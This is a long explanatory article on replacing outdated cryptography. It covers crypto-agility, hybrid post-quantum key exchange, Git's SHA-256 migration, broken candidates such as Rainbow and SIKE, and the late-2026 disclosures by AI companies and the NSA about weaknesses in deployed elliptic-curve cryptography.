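Removing outdated cryptography can cut people off from things they need. In March 2020 Mozilla turned TLS 1.0 and 1.1 back on in Firefox soon after disabling them, because some government websites with coronavirus information still depended on them. Some older RADIUS equipment cannot use TLS, so a company would have to buy new hardware to replace MD5 properly. One administrator replied to WillAftring that his company had thousands of Linux key files that relied on RC4, and that replacing them would take until autumn or winter 2026.

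Mail server operators argue instead, in Feisty Duck's summary, that any encryption is better than none. If an old mail server cannot use modern encryption, refusing its connection may lead it to send the message unencrypted. That is a sound reason to accept weak encryption for that message. But DROWN showed that an operator who used the same key for a website also put the website's visitors at risk, who gained nothing from the old protocol.

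Compatibility therefore justifies a narrow exception much better than a weak default. A company with one old database that needs RC4 can allow RC4 for just that database's account and give the account a long random password. If the company allows RC4 for the whole network instead, the database works just as well, but an intruder can attack every account that has no setting of its own. Equipment that needs an old protocol can likewise have its own server and key.

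An exception also makes someone responsible for the risk. Under the old default, a hospital could be exposed without anyone there having chosen RC4 or knowing that it was on. Now an administrator has to name the account that needs RC4. Microsoft could probably have made this change years earlier. Its *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) dates AES support in Windows Server to 2008, and Microsoft stopped supporting the last version without AES in 2015.

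## Designing systems so that algorithms can be replaced

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding or halting the system that uses it. This has to include removing the weak algorithm, which can be much harder than adding a stronger one, as Microsoft found with RC4.

The IETF's advice on replacing algorithms is RFC 7696, *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015). It calls a protocol agile when it can easily move from one set of algorithms to a better one. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (CSWP 39; Barker, Chen et al., 2025, updated June 2026) extends the idea to software, hardware and whole organisations, and adds that security and normal operations must continue during the change.

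### Protocols, software and organisations

A protocol needs a way to name the algorithm in use. TLS gives each algorithm a number from a public register, so adding one only takes a new number, and older servers ignore numbers they do not recognise. The first Wi-Fi standard, by contrast, specified WEP as the only encryption method, and many of its other details were built around WEP. Housley recalls that replacing WEP after researchers broke it took a very large effort.

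To let software load a new algorithm, programmers usually keep cryptography in a separate library that the application calls when it needs to encrypt something. In January 2026, for example, Chao (2026) announced in *Implement JEP 527* that Java's developers had added three hybrid key exchanges to its TLS library. The change affected 1,879 lines in 22 files, but programs that use the library's defaults need no changes. An administrator can also set rules in such a library. A bank could block encryption with Triple DES while still allowing decryption, which is how NIST's "legacy use" status works in practice.

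An organisation needs to know where it uses cryptography and who can change it. Being able to replace an algorithm in one part of a system does not make up for being unable to replace it in another. By 2016 TLS could specify SHA-256 and every CA could sign with it, but Worldpay's payment terminals still could not check the signatures.

Even an easy replacement is slow. Housley estimates that SHA-256 took more than five years to get from protocol specifications to widespread use, although the specifications were straightforward. Many software makers waited until their next major release to add it, customers took years to install and configure that release, and some hardware never received an update. He therefore recommends that standards writers announce changes early, for example by marking an algorithm "MUST-" when it is compulsory today but likely to lose that status.

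### Negotiated and versioned designs

TLS lets the two sides of a connection negotiate which algorithms to use, so nobody has to coordinate a change across millions of independent sites and browsers. A website can add a new algorithm and keep the old one for visitors who have not updated. Its owner can then watch the old one's share of connections fall before switching it off.

Making algorithms replaceable adds complexity. Suppose a protocol supports five key exchanges, four signature schemes, six ciphers and three hash functions. A register that numbers every complete combination needs 360 entries. Numbering each algorithm separately takes only 18, but the software must then work out which combinations are acceptable. Either way, testers cannot cover everything equally well, and bugs in rarely used code can go unnoticed for years. Attackers can also exploit the negotiation between algorithms,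 as Logjam showed. Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Against Cipher Agility in Cryptography Protocols* compares such designs to a wall built as a lattice of mortar so that the residents can swap the bricks.

WireGuard, a program for encrypted tunnels between computers, deliberately offers no choice of algorithms (Donenfeld, 2017). Every connection uses the same elliptic curve, cipher and hash function, so an attacker has no weaker option to select and an administrator has no algorithm settings to get wrong. If one of the algorithms fails, everyone has to update their software.

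When Donenfeld proposed including WireGuard in Linux in 2018, the Linux developer James Bottomley objected that its algorithms would certainly need replacing one day. The developers would then have to either cut off every user who had not updated or rush to add support for several versions, which would lead to mistakes. He asked for support for two versions from the start. Donenfeld (2018), in *WireGuard: Secure Network Tunnel*, replied that the protocol was already strictly versioned. Each message begins with a type number, so a new version can use new types and run beside the old one.

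WireGuard can change its algorithms, but moving to post-quantum ones would be harder because their keys are much bigger. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve cryptography it uses now. According to *Revisiting PQ WireGuard* (Hashimoto, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), each handshake message has to fit in one packet of about 1,200 bytes. WireGuard's opening message takes 148 bytes, so adding the 1,184-byte public key of ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version of ML-KEM, would exceed that limit. An earlier post-quantum design used Classic McEliece, which has short ciphertexts but public keys of at least 261,120 bytes, while the keys WireGuard's users currently exchange are 32 bytes, short enough to paste into an email.

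In April 2026, *Adding message type 5/6 for PQC*, a message on the project's mailing list, proposed two new message types that would add post-quantum secrets to the existing handshake. The type numbers were therefore useful in the way Donenfeld had described. But another message, *Export noise primitives for additional "chain key ratcheting"*, noted that, as far as its writer knew, Linux did not yet contain the post-quantum algorithms, which would delay any new version.

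The better design depends largely on who controls the two ends. A company that runs 50 WireGuard machines can update them all within a few weeks and has a simpler system the rest of the time, but no single owner can update the whole web. The two designs have also become more alike. More than 300 cipher suites were available for TLS 1.2, while TLS 1.3 started with five and negotiates the key exchange separately. If WireGuard ever runs two versions side by side, its developers will have to stop attackers from forcing users back to the old one.

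### How hybrid key exchange works

A hybrid key exchange makes replacement less risky, because users can adopt a new algorithm before they fully trust it. The one most browsers use is called X25519MLKEM768. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, or RFC 10024, define it as a single key exchange with its own number, 4588, so TLS needed no new negotiation to support it. When a customer connects to the bank:

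1. The browser makes a fresh ML-KEM key pair and a random X25519 secret. It sends the ML-KEM public key, followed by the number it computed from its X25519 secret.
2. The server uses the ML-KEM public key to produce a secret, K₁, and a ciphertext from which only the browser can recover it. It also picks an X25519 secret of its own and combines it with the browser's number to get another secret, K₂.
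3. The server sends back the ciphertext and its own X25519 number.
4. The browser decrypts the ciphertext to get K₁, and combines its X25519 secret with the server's number to get K₂.
5. Both sides join the two secrets into one string, K₁ ‖ K₂, and feed it into the hash-based procedure from which TLS derives all its keys.

| Data | ML-KEM-768 part | X25519 part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser's message | 1,184 bytes | 32 bytes | 1,216 bytes |
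| Server's message | 1,088 bytes | 32 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| Joined secret (never sent) | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |

If an eavesdropper breaks X25519 and learns K₂, half of the joined string is still unknown, and the eavesdropper cannot compute the hash without it. The same is true if ML-KEM fails and X25519 holds. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) cites a proof of this, which assumes that the hash procedure's output stays unpredictable as long as either input is secret.

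The two strengths do not add up in bits. The attacker can break each part separately, so if the parts have strengths of a and b bits, the total work is

2^a + 2^b.

A hybrid of two parts with 128 bits of security each has 129 bits, not 256. It protects against the complete failure of one part but adds almost no strength when both are sound. It also fails if both parts share a flaw. For example, if both rely on the same random-number generator, an attacker who can predict its output can learn both secrets. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn designers of other protocols against copying the method without a new analysis, because the proof relies on how TLS ties its keys to the record of the negotiation.

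In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of X25519 and SIKE on real connections. Researchers broke SIKE three years later, but the hybrid still protected recordings of those connections because an attacker would also have to break X25519.

### The case against hybrids

The main objection to hybrids is that they give organisations more to build, test and eventually remove. Barker and colleagues point out that an organisation may have to migrate twice, from the old algorithm to the hybrid and then from the hybrid to the post-quantum algorithm alone. The NSA had long advised against hybrids for national security systems. Valsorda takes its change of position in December 2026 as a sign that it had mainly wanted simplicity, rather than weaker encryption as some critics suspected.

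The objection is fairly weak for key exchange because the X25519 part makes up less than 3 per cent of the browser's message. Nobody has a pressing reason to remove it, even after a quantum computer makes it useless. In *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, Sardar (2026) prefers hybrids to ML-KEM alone until such a computer exists.

The objection to hybrids is stronger for signatures. A hybrid signature needs two certified public keys, and setting up a new root certificate that all software trusts is expensive. An organisation might have to pay for a hybrid root and later a purely post-quantum one. It can instead run an old and a new certificate system in parallel and stop issuing certificates from the old one when nobody needs it. Until then, its software has to check two chains of certificates. Hybrid signatures are also less urgent for connections, because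 a later forgery cannot affect past sessions.

Government buyers also need validated products, and Ivezic reported that hybrids can qualify under IR 8547. NIST's rules also influence the order in which hybrids join their secrets. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, NIST allows software to derive keys from two joined secrets if an approved method produced the first. X25519 is not approved, so X25519MLKEM768 puts the ML-KEM secret first. Two other hybrids put the elliptic-curve secret first because NIST has approved their curves and certified software for those curves is more common.

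The web has adopted this hybrid quickly. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the requests people made through its network used post-quantum key exchange, mostly in this form. A few browser makers and large networks had turned it on by default, so most website owners did not have to act. The figure counts requests rather than sites, so many smaller sites and internal systems may still lack it. Hybrids are also spreading to other protocols. Cloudflare has since released one for IPsec, which companies use to link their offices, and confirmed that it works with Cisco and Fortinet equipment.

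### Git's move from SHA-1 to SHA-256

Replacing an algorithm is far harder in Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to their code, than in TLS. Git keeps the algorithm's output permanently, whereas TLS discards it when the session ends.

Git identifies everything it stores by a hash of its contents, and most projects still use SHA-1 for this. A directory listing contains the hashes of its files, and a commit, which records one change, contains the hashes of a directory listing and of the previous commit. A single 20-byte hash therefore identifies a project's entire history, and a programmer who signs one commit vouches for everything that led up to it.

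A new hash function changes all of these names. Each file gets a new name, which changes the contents of every listing that mentions it, which changes every commit. Old signatures no longer match the rewritten commits. Names that people have quoted in bug reports and build scripts no longer refer to anything. Much of Git's code was also written for 20-byte names, whereas SHA-256 produces 32 bytes.

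In May 2017, three months after the first public SHA-1 collision, Git's developers switched as a stopgap to a version of SHA-1 that recognises traces of known collision attacks and rejects the files. In 2018 they chose SHA-256 as the successor. They plan for each converted project to keep a table that matches SHA-1 names with SHA-256 names. Git would use the table to translate when it exchanges data with a server that still uses SHA-1, and would rebuild the original form of an old commit to check its signature.

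Programmers have been able to create Git projects that use SHA-256 since October 2020, and Git's developers stopped labelling them experimental in August 2023. But in late 2025 the translation between SHA-1 and SHA-256 was still unfinished, and GitHub, the largest host of Git projects, did not accept SHA-256. Programmers who switched early could not use GitHub for those projects, much as a CA that gave up SHA-1 early would have lost its customers. The developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new projects in Git 3.0, which should put pressure on hosts to support it. Existing projects will stay on SHA-1 until their owners convert them.

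The stopgap has made this delay tolerable because it blocks the published collision attacks, but it may not detect one that works differently.

### Hardware that cannot change

Git's developers can at least send out new code. Some devices contain cryptography that nobody can alter after the factory has made the chip.

When a cash machine starts, a small program fixed in its chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the software that runs the hardware. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and checks the next layer of software in the same way. Engineers call the fixed program and the public key it uses a hardware root of trust. They make it unchangeable because an attacker who could replace it could make the machine accept any software.

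If someone learns to forge that type of signature, the manufacturer cannot repair the machine with an update. The chip would still accept forged firmware, and the signature on the update would no longer prove that the manufacturer made it. The bank would have to replace the chip or, more likely, the whole machine. In December 2026 the NSA told owners of national security systems to give priority to these signatures when they buy equipment, because the signatures may be impossible to update afterwards. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reprints the advice.

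For such devices, the buyer must rely on a security margin instead of agility. Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative version of each algorithm, chosen to last as long as the device. The NSA's list for firmware includes LMS and XMSS, two signature schemes whose security depends only on a hash function. Each key can sign only a limited number of times, and the signer must keep careful count, but a manufacturer that issues a few updates a year can do this. A chip can also contain two unrelated signature schemes and require a valid signature from each.

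Devices that accept updates may still lack the memory or processing power for a new algorithm. An RSA signature with a 3072-bit key takes 384 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, the new standard signature scheme, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. The NSA therefore asks buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power. If an old system cannot be changed, its owner can sometimes put a separate device in front of it to encrypt its traffic with current algorithms. This protects the connection but not the old system's startup process.

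### Why the inventory comes first

A cryptographic inventory is a list of the places where an organisation uses cryptography, with enough detail to decide what to replace and in what order. The bank's might begin like this:

| Use | Algorithm | How long it must hold | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website key exchange | X25519 | As long as customers' records stay secret | Update the server software |
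| Mortgage signatures | RSA, 2048 bits | 20 years | Use a new scheme and re-sign old contracts |
| Old backups | Triple DES | Until the bank may delete them | Encrypt them again |
| Cash-machine firmware | Elliptic curve | The life of the machine | Buy new machines |

The NSA lists a cryptographic inventory as the first of three steps, before risk assessment and replacement. An organisation cannot replace cryptography it has overlooked, as in the Microsoft licensing service that Flame's creators exploited or the mail servers that exposed websites to DROWN.

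The inventory also shows which replacements are already late. Michele Mosca, a researcher in quantum computing, proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement will take, and z the number of years until an attack is possible. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose a bank's sessions must stay secret for ten years, changing the key exchange takes four years, and an attack arrives in twelve. Sessions from the last two years before the change is complete will become readable before their ten years are up. The bank can't control when the attack arrives and has little influence over how long sessions must stay secret, so its only option is to change the key exchange faster, which crypto-agility makes possible.

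An inventory of the cryptography an organisation uses is difficult to compile because a network scan can find the algorithms that servers offer, but not a cipher inside a purchased program or an archive on a disconnected disk. Barker and colleagues want suppliers to provide machine-readable lists of the cryptography in their products. They also advise organisations to repeat the inventory continuously, since every new purchase can make it incomplete.

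### Having something to switch to

The ability to replace an algorithm helps only if a trusted replacement exists. When DES became too weak in the 1990s, no successor was ready, so NIST approved Triple DES as a temporary measure in 1999. AES followed in 2001, but Triple DES stayed in use for more than 20 years. Customers who followed the advice to replace MD5 with SHA-1 got a function with a similar design, and nine years later a related attack worked against SHA-1 too.

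A useful replacement has to rely on a different mathematical problem from the algorithm it replaces. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on lattice problems, so one discovery could weaken both. NIST has standardised an alternative signature scheme, SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, but its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA's smallest. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

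An approved backup algorithm still has to be added to software before anyone can use it. Housley recommends that protocols ideally require two unrelated sets of algorithms, so that the second is already installed everywhere if the first fails. He says people must also use the second set regularly, because otherwise they won't discover its bugs until they need it. Supporting two sets brings back some of the complexity that WireGuard's design avoids, and a small device may not have room for both.

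## When an attack arrives before the planned retirement date

Users of MD5, SHA-1, RC4 and Triple DES had at least eleven years between the first warning and a practical attack. Two candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition were broken in 2022 with far less warning. In December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of government systems to change algorithms faster because of discoveries it did not describe, so the owners had to act without knowing what had gone wrong.

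### Rainbow and SIKE

NIST began its post-quantum cryptography competition in 2016 and accepted 69 candidates in December 2017. It published the designs in full and invited anyone to attack them. During the first round, designers withdrew five candidates after other researchers found attacks. Rainbow and SIKE lasted more than four years before researchers broke them.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three finalists for signatures by 2022. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution that matches the hash of the message. Finding a solution normally takes far too long, but the signer knows a secret set of points at which every equation gives zero and can use them to solve the equations quickly. The smallest version in the second round had 64 equations in 96 unknowns.

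*Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Ward Beullens, 2022) showed how to find Rainbow's secret points. The attacker picks a random point and derives 64 linear equations from it. About one time in 15, one of the secret points also satisfies these equations. They eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, so the attacker has to solve the quadratic equations in only 32. A single secret point is enough to work out the rest of the key. The attack took 53 hours on average.

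Larger keys would have made the attack impractical. But Rainbow would then have had little advantage over Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), the simpler scheme it was based on, which the attack does not affect. NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022.

SIKE was a method of agreeing on keys, with unusually short keys. Each side starts from the same elliptic curve, follows a secret path to another curve and publishes the curve it reaches. Each side also has to publish where its path takes certain points, so that both can arrive at the same key. From 2017, researchers used this extra information to attack variants of SIKE, but the attacks did not work on SIKE itself.

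On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, in which they used a theorem Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 to reconstruct the path from the extra points. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, and the largest, which the designers had meant to be as strong as AES-256, in under 21 hours. The theorem was older than SIKE, but few cryptographers knew that part of mathematics.

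Almost nobody had to replace Rainbow or SIKE, because neither was a standard. NIST had held SIKE back for further study, and Google and Cloudflare, in the one large trial of it, had used it in a hybrid with a conventional algorithm. The competition worked as NIST intended. But Rainbow was broken 17 years after it was published, and SIKE 11 years after its basic idea was published, so a scheme can survive many years of public study and still fail within days.

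NIST is still running a competition for further signature schemes. On 21 May 2026 it moved nine candidates into a two-year evaluation, according to *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?* (Hay, 2026). The nine include UOV; SQIsign, whose design now uses the mathematics that broke SIKE; and HAWK, which Anthropic's researchers weakened two months later.

### A false alarm in April 2024

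On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. The paper described a nine-step quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. ML-KEM relies on a version of this problem. The algorithm needed errors that were smaller, relative to the other numbers, than those in ML-KEM. It would not have broken ML-KEM directly, but it would have cast doubt on the whole family of schemes ML-KEM belongs to.

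Eight days later Hongxun Wu and, independently, Thomas Vidick found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the main claim the same day. An organisation that had stopped its move to ML-KEM on 10 April would have lost time unnecessarily. Wu and Vidick could find the mistake because Chen had published the whole argument.

### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice results to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, before publishing them, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. By the last weekend of the month, people online were speculating that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. No public evidence confirmed a practical break, as Otto (2026) noted on 29 November in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.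 Amid the rumors, cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members work at universities and companies. CIRG offers advice on how to disclose a break and inform the people affected.

Anthropic published its papers on 30 November, and CIRG published a review the same day. The main result is a quantum algorithm for lattices that consist of k structured blocks of size n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives a running time that, for a fixed k, has the form

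n^(c × log₂ n),

where c is a constant that depends on k. ML-KEM uses n = 256, so the attack takes about 2^(64c) operations. If c were 1, the result would be 2^64 and cryptographers would have to abandon ML-KEM. If c were 16, it would be 2^1024. The reviewers estimated that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

The formula matters more for how security grows with n. Cryptographers had believed that doubling n would roughly double the strength in bits. Under the new attack, doubling n would raise the exponent only from 64c to 81c, about 27 per cent. ML-KEM, however, keeps n at 256 and reaches its higher security levels by increasing k.

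Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA or elliptic curves. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, and asked NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics.

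### The warnings of 2 to 6 December

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release, reprinted by Design & Reuse, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. Edoardo Persichetti, who has worked on mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

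The NSA and two other US agencies issued a calmer statement the same day, saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster migration (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

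Many readers connected the warning with the lattice papers of two days earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the warning as following from those papers. A bank's security team could have concluded that ML-KEM was the algorithm at risk and delayed adopting it, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their planned transitions aggressively, starting with high-risk systems. It also said it was "both prudent and urgent" for NIST and other cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

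Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up the confusion on 5 December by confirming that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies also announced that they would finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner.

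Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, supported the companies' account. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). By 6 December, neither the companies nor the agencies had named the affected algorithms or said what resources an attack would require.

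### What outsiders infer about the algorithms

Valsorda argued on 2 December that the NSA was warning about elliptic curves with keys of about 256 bits. These include P-256, a standard curve common in certificates, and the curve used in X25519. His main evidence is an instruction to look for algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists. The table lists the NSA's examples and what each covers in practice.

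| Algorithm the NSA tells owners to look for | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 | P-256 and X25519, among others |
| EdDSA signatures | Mainly Ed25519, on a 256-bit curve |
| Pairing-based cryptography | Mostly schemes whose security rests on groups of about 256 bits |
| DSA and old Diffie-Hellman groups | Methods that have nearly disappeared from the web |

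RSA is not among the examples. The NSA recommends 3072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 for the root keys of certificate systems that cannot yet move to ML-DSA. In a footnote, it also allows 2048-bit RSA for some old equipment. Valsorda concludes that the smaller curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if someone were also close to building a large quantum computer, and the agencies mentioned no such progress. He sees the NSA's acceptance of hybrid key exchange, which it had long advised against, as another sign of haste. He thinks the phrase "immediate and widespread" does not rule out an attack that only a few rich organisations could afford.

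A larger curve could help against such an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack reduced the strength of every curve by a third. P-256 would fall from 128 bits to 85, close to Schneier's practical limit for brute force, while P-384 would fall from 192 bits to 128. Valsorda still considers P-384 and RSA only temporary substitutes, because the attack may improve.

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that earlier NSA guidance already required P-384 or RSA with at least 3072 bits, so the agency would have listed the same algorithms with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken and, under its current rules, had never approved them for the systems it was addressing. This weakens Valsorda's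 reading considerably, because requirements set before 2026 are not evidence of a discovery made that year.

Better evidence came a day later, when Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that the browser would stop trusting CA keys on P-256 from 15 March 2027 but continue to accept P-384 and RSA. The threat of quantum computers cannot explain this difference, because cryptographers had expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time. That expectation was one reason Hurst's former company had chosen P-256, which is smaller and faster. Google also created much of the work for itself, because its own CA issued about two thirds of the affected certificates, by Hurst's count. Hurst now thinks Chrome's rule supports Valsorda. He adds that Mozilla has described a significant advance in attacks by ordinary computers on at least one widely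 used public-key system.

Chrome's decision still does not prove the inference. Google has not given a technical reason, and it may have followed the NSA's list. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who says the company was briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He may know of a problem with RSA, or he may have named both because post-quantum algorithms are meant to replace them. On the public evidence, a weakness in 256-bit curves is the most likely explanation. There is no good public evidence of a new weakness in RSA.

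### How the web and governments responded

Chrome gave website owners 102 days' notice, whereas more than two years passed between its first SHA-1 warnings and its SHA-1 ban. It could move this quickly because the rule is narrow. Chrome will check the keys of the certificate authorities (CAs) above a website but not the website's own key, and it exempts private CAs. The keys it checks are the ones a forger could do the most damage with.

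Eight of the 43 companies that run CAs in Chrome's programme have P-256 keys, on a total of 340 CA certificates. Some had already prepared an alternative. SSL.com had 48 intermediates (the certificates a CA uses to issue website certificates) on larger curves and only four on P-256. But all nine of Google's elliptic-curve intermediates used P-256. Hurst notes that the work comes at a time of year when most operations teams freeze changes to their systems.

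If the curves do turn out to be weak, ML-KEM would still protect connections that use the hybrid in current browsers. Recordings of older sessions have no such protection, and Valsorda warns that attackers may be able to read them much sooner than anyone expected. The hybrid also does not protect signatures. Hurst points out that an attacker who could forge them might impersonate a server or sign a false software update without waiting for a quantum computer.

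In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues that most people do not face the same threat as the NSA. The agency has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he doubts that anyone will care about his Amazon purchases by then. This is a good reason for an ordinary business not to panic about recorded traffic, but it is less reassuring about forged certificates, which could harm a bank's customers on the day they appear.

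Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Britain's NCSC referred organisations with valuable data or critical systems to its existing deadline of 1 January 2031 for their most important work, and continued to recommend a measured approach for most other users.

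Some of the NSA's steps cannot happen immediately. An agency must first find out where it uses cryptography, and it has to set up new certificate authorities before it can issue certificates from them. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between starting a transition immediately and finishing it immediately. Installing algorithms on equipment that cannot handle them would itself cause failures. Federal buyers also had little to choose from, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had FIPS 140-3 certification by September.

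### Retiring an algorithm on secret evidence

When browsers rejected SHA-1, anyone could read the attacks, repeat parts of them and estimate the price of a collision. In December 2026 a bank could do none of this and had to rely on people who had seen the evidence. It could not tell whether to replace its elliptic-curve certificates before its RSA keys, or whether an attack would cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

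The claims are more believable because two competing companies reported weaknesses separately and a British official confirmed that the discovery was valid. Google and both AI companies also took on expensive work that they would probably not have chosen without good cause. But outsiders do not know whether the two companies found the same weakness, and few independent cryptographers can examine either result. A serious argument can still fail at its last step, as Chen's 2024 paper did.

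The NSA's history makes it harder to trust. In 1974, while designing DES, a team at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing how differences between messages pass through them. The NSA already knew of the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM had designed DES to resist the attack but could not explain its design choices, and for years many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in the cipher. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained the choices in 1994, after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had rediscovered and published the technique.

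Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years helped protect DES users from other attackers, but it harmed people who used ciphers whose designers didn't know the method. The method broke the eight-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, with only a few thousand chosen messages. FEAL's designers could have avoided the weakness if they had known what the NSA knew.

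In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it removed P-256 from its approved list, restored RSA, and told suppliers that had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It cited quantum computers as the reason and said older RSA systems would stay in use for longer than it had planned, but the decision has not been fully explained.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had found a weakness in the smaller curves. The new list required 192 bits of strength from elliptic curves but accepted RSA keys with only 128 bits, although quantum computers threaten both. Wang also thinks the NSA could hardly trust P-384 in 2026 if it had learned of the attack only recently.

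Part of this has a simpler explanation. The NSA's older list had a lower tier for secret information and a higher one for top secret information, and in 2015 the agency kept only the higher. This removed AES-128 and SHA-256 along with P-256, and nobody takes the removal of those two as a sign that they are broken. The return of RSA needs another explanation, and the agency's remark about old systems is a plausible one. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new also counts against Wang's theory, although an agency that had kept such a secret might say the same. Outsiders cannot settle the question without documents that the NSA has not released.

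### Arguments for withholding and for publishing

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing a method would help attackers immediately, while defenders may need years to replace certificates, devices and software. Publication would also let more people read recorded messages that no later update can protect.

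The case for withholding weakens if others are likely to make the same discovery. The two companies made it separately, and they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Wang expects a Chinese model to reach the result within months to a year. That is only a guess. Even if the secret lasted a year, it would protect users only if they replaced the weak algorithms in that time. The NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret when far fewer people studied ciphers and none had help from AI.

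Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports withholding details of a discovery while experts assess it and prepare a defence. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes this caution from slowing research itself. She argues that confidence in cryptography comes from decades of open study and peer review, and that neither national borders nor a few AI companies can contain mathematical discoveries. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

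Anthropic and OpenAI cite her to defend testing their models against cryptography, and her article supports that testing. It gives less support to indefinite secrecy, because peer reviewers cannot examine an unpublished method. The companies have not announced a publication date, so users cannot tell whether the secrecy is meant to allow time for a migration or has become permanent.

Some information would help defenders more than attackers. The companies could name the affected algorithms and key sizes and give a rough cost for the attack. This would show other researchers where to look, but Valsorda's article and Chrome's announcement have already largely done so. The companies could also let independent cryptographers check the work in confidence, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers. To prove that they have an attack without revealing how it works, they could recover the private key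 for a public challenge on a smaller curve, if the attack is on curves.

CIRG asks AI companies for another kind of disclosure: what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic and OpenAI have stated that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, but not how much effort went into trying to break those standards. An hour of failed attempts would be weak evidence that ML-KEM is secure, while several months of failed attempts with the best available models would be a strong reason to trust it. Publishing the amount of effort would give an attacker almost no help.

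### Schedules made for slower research

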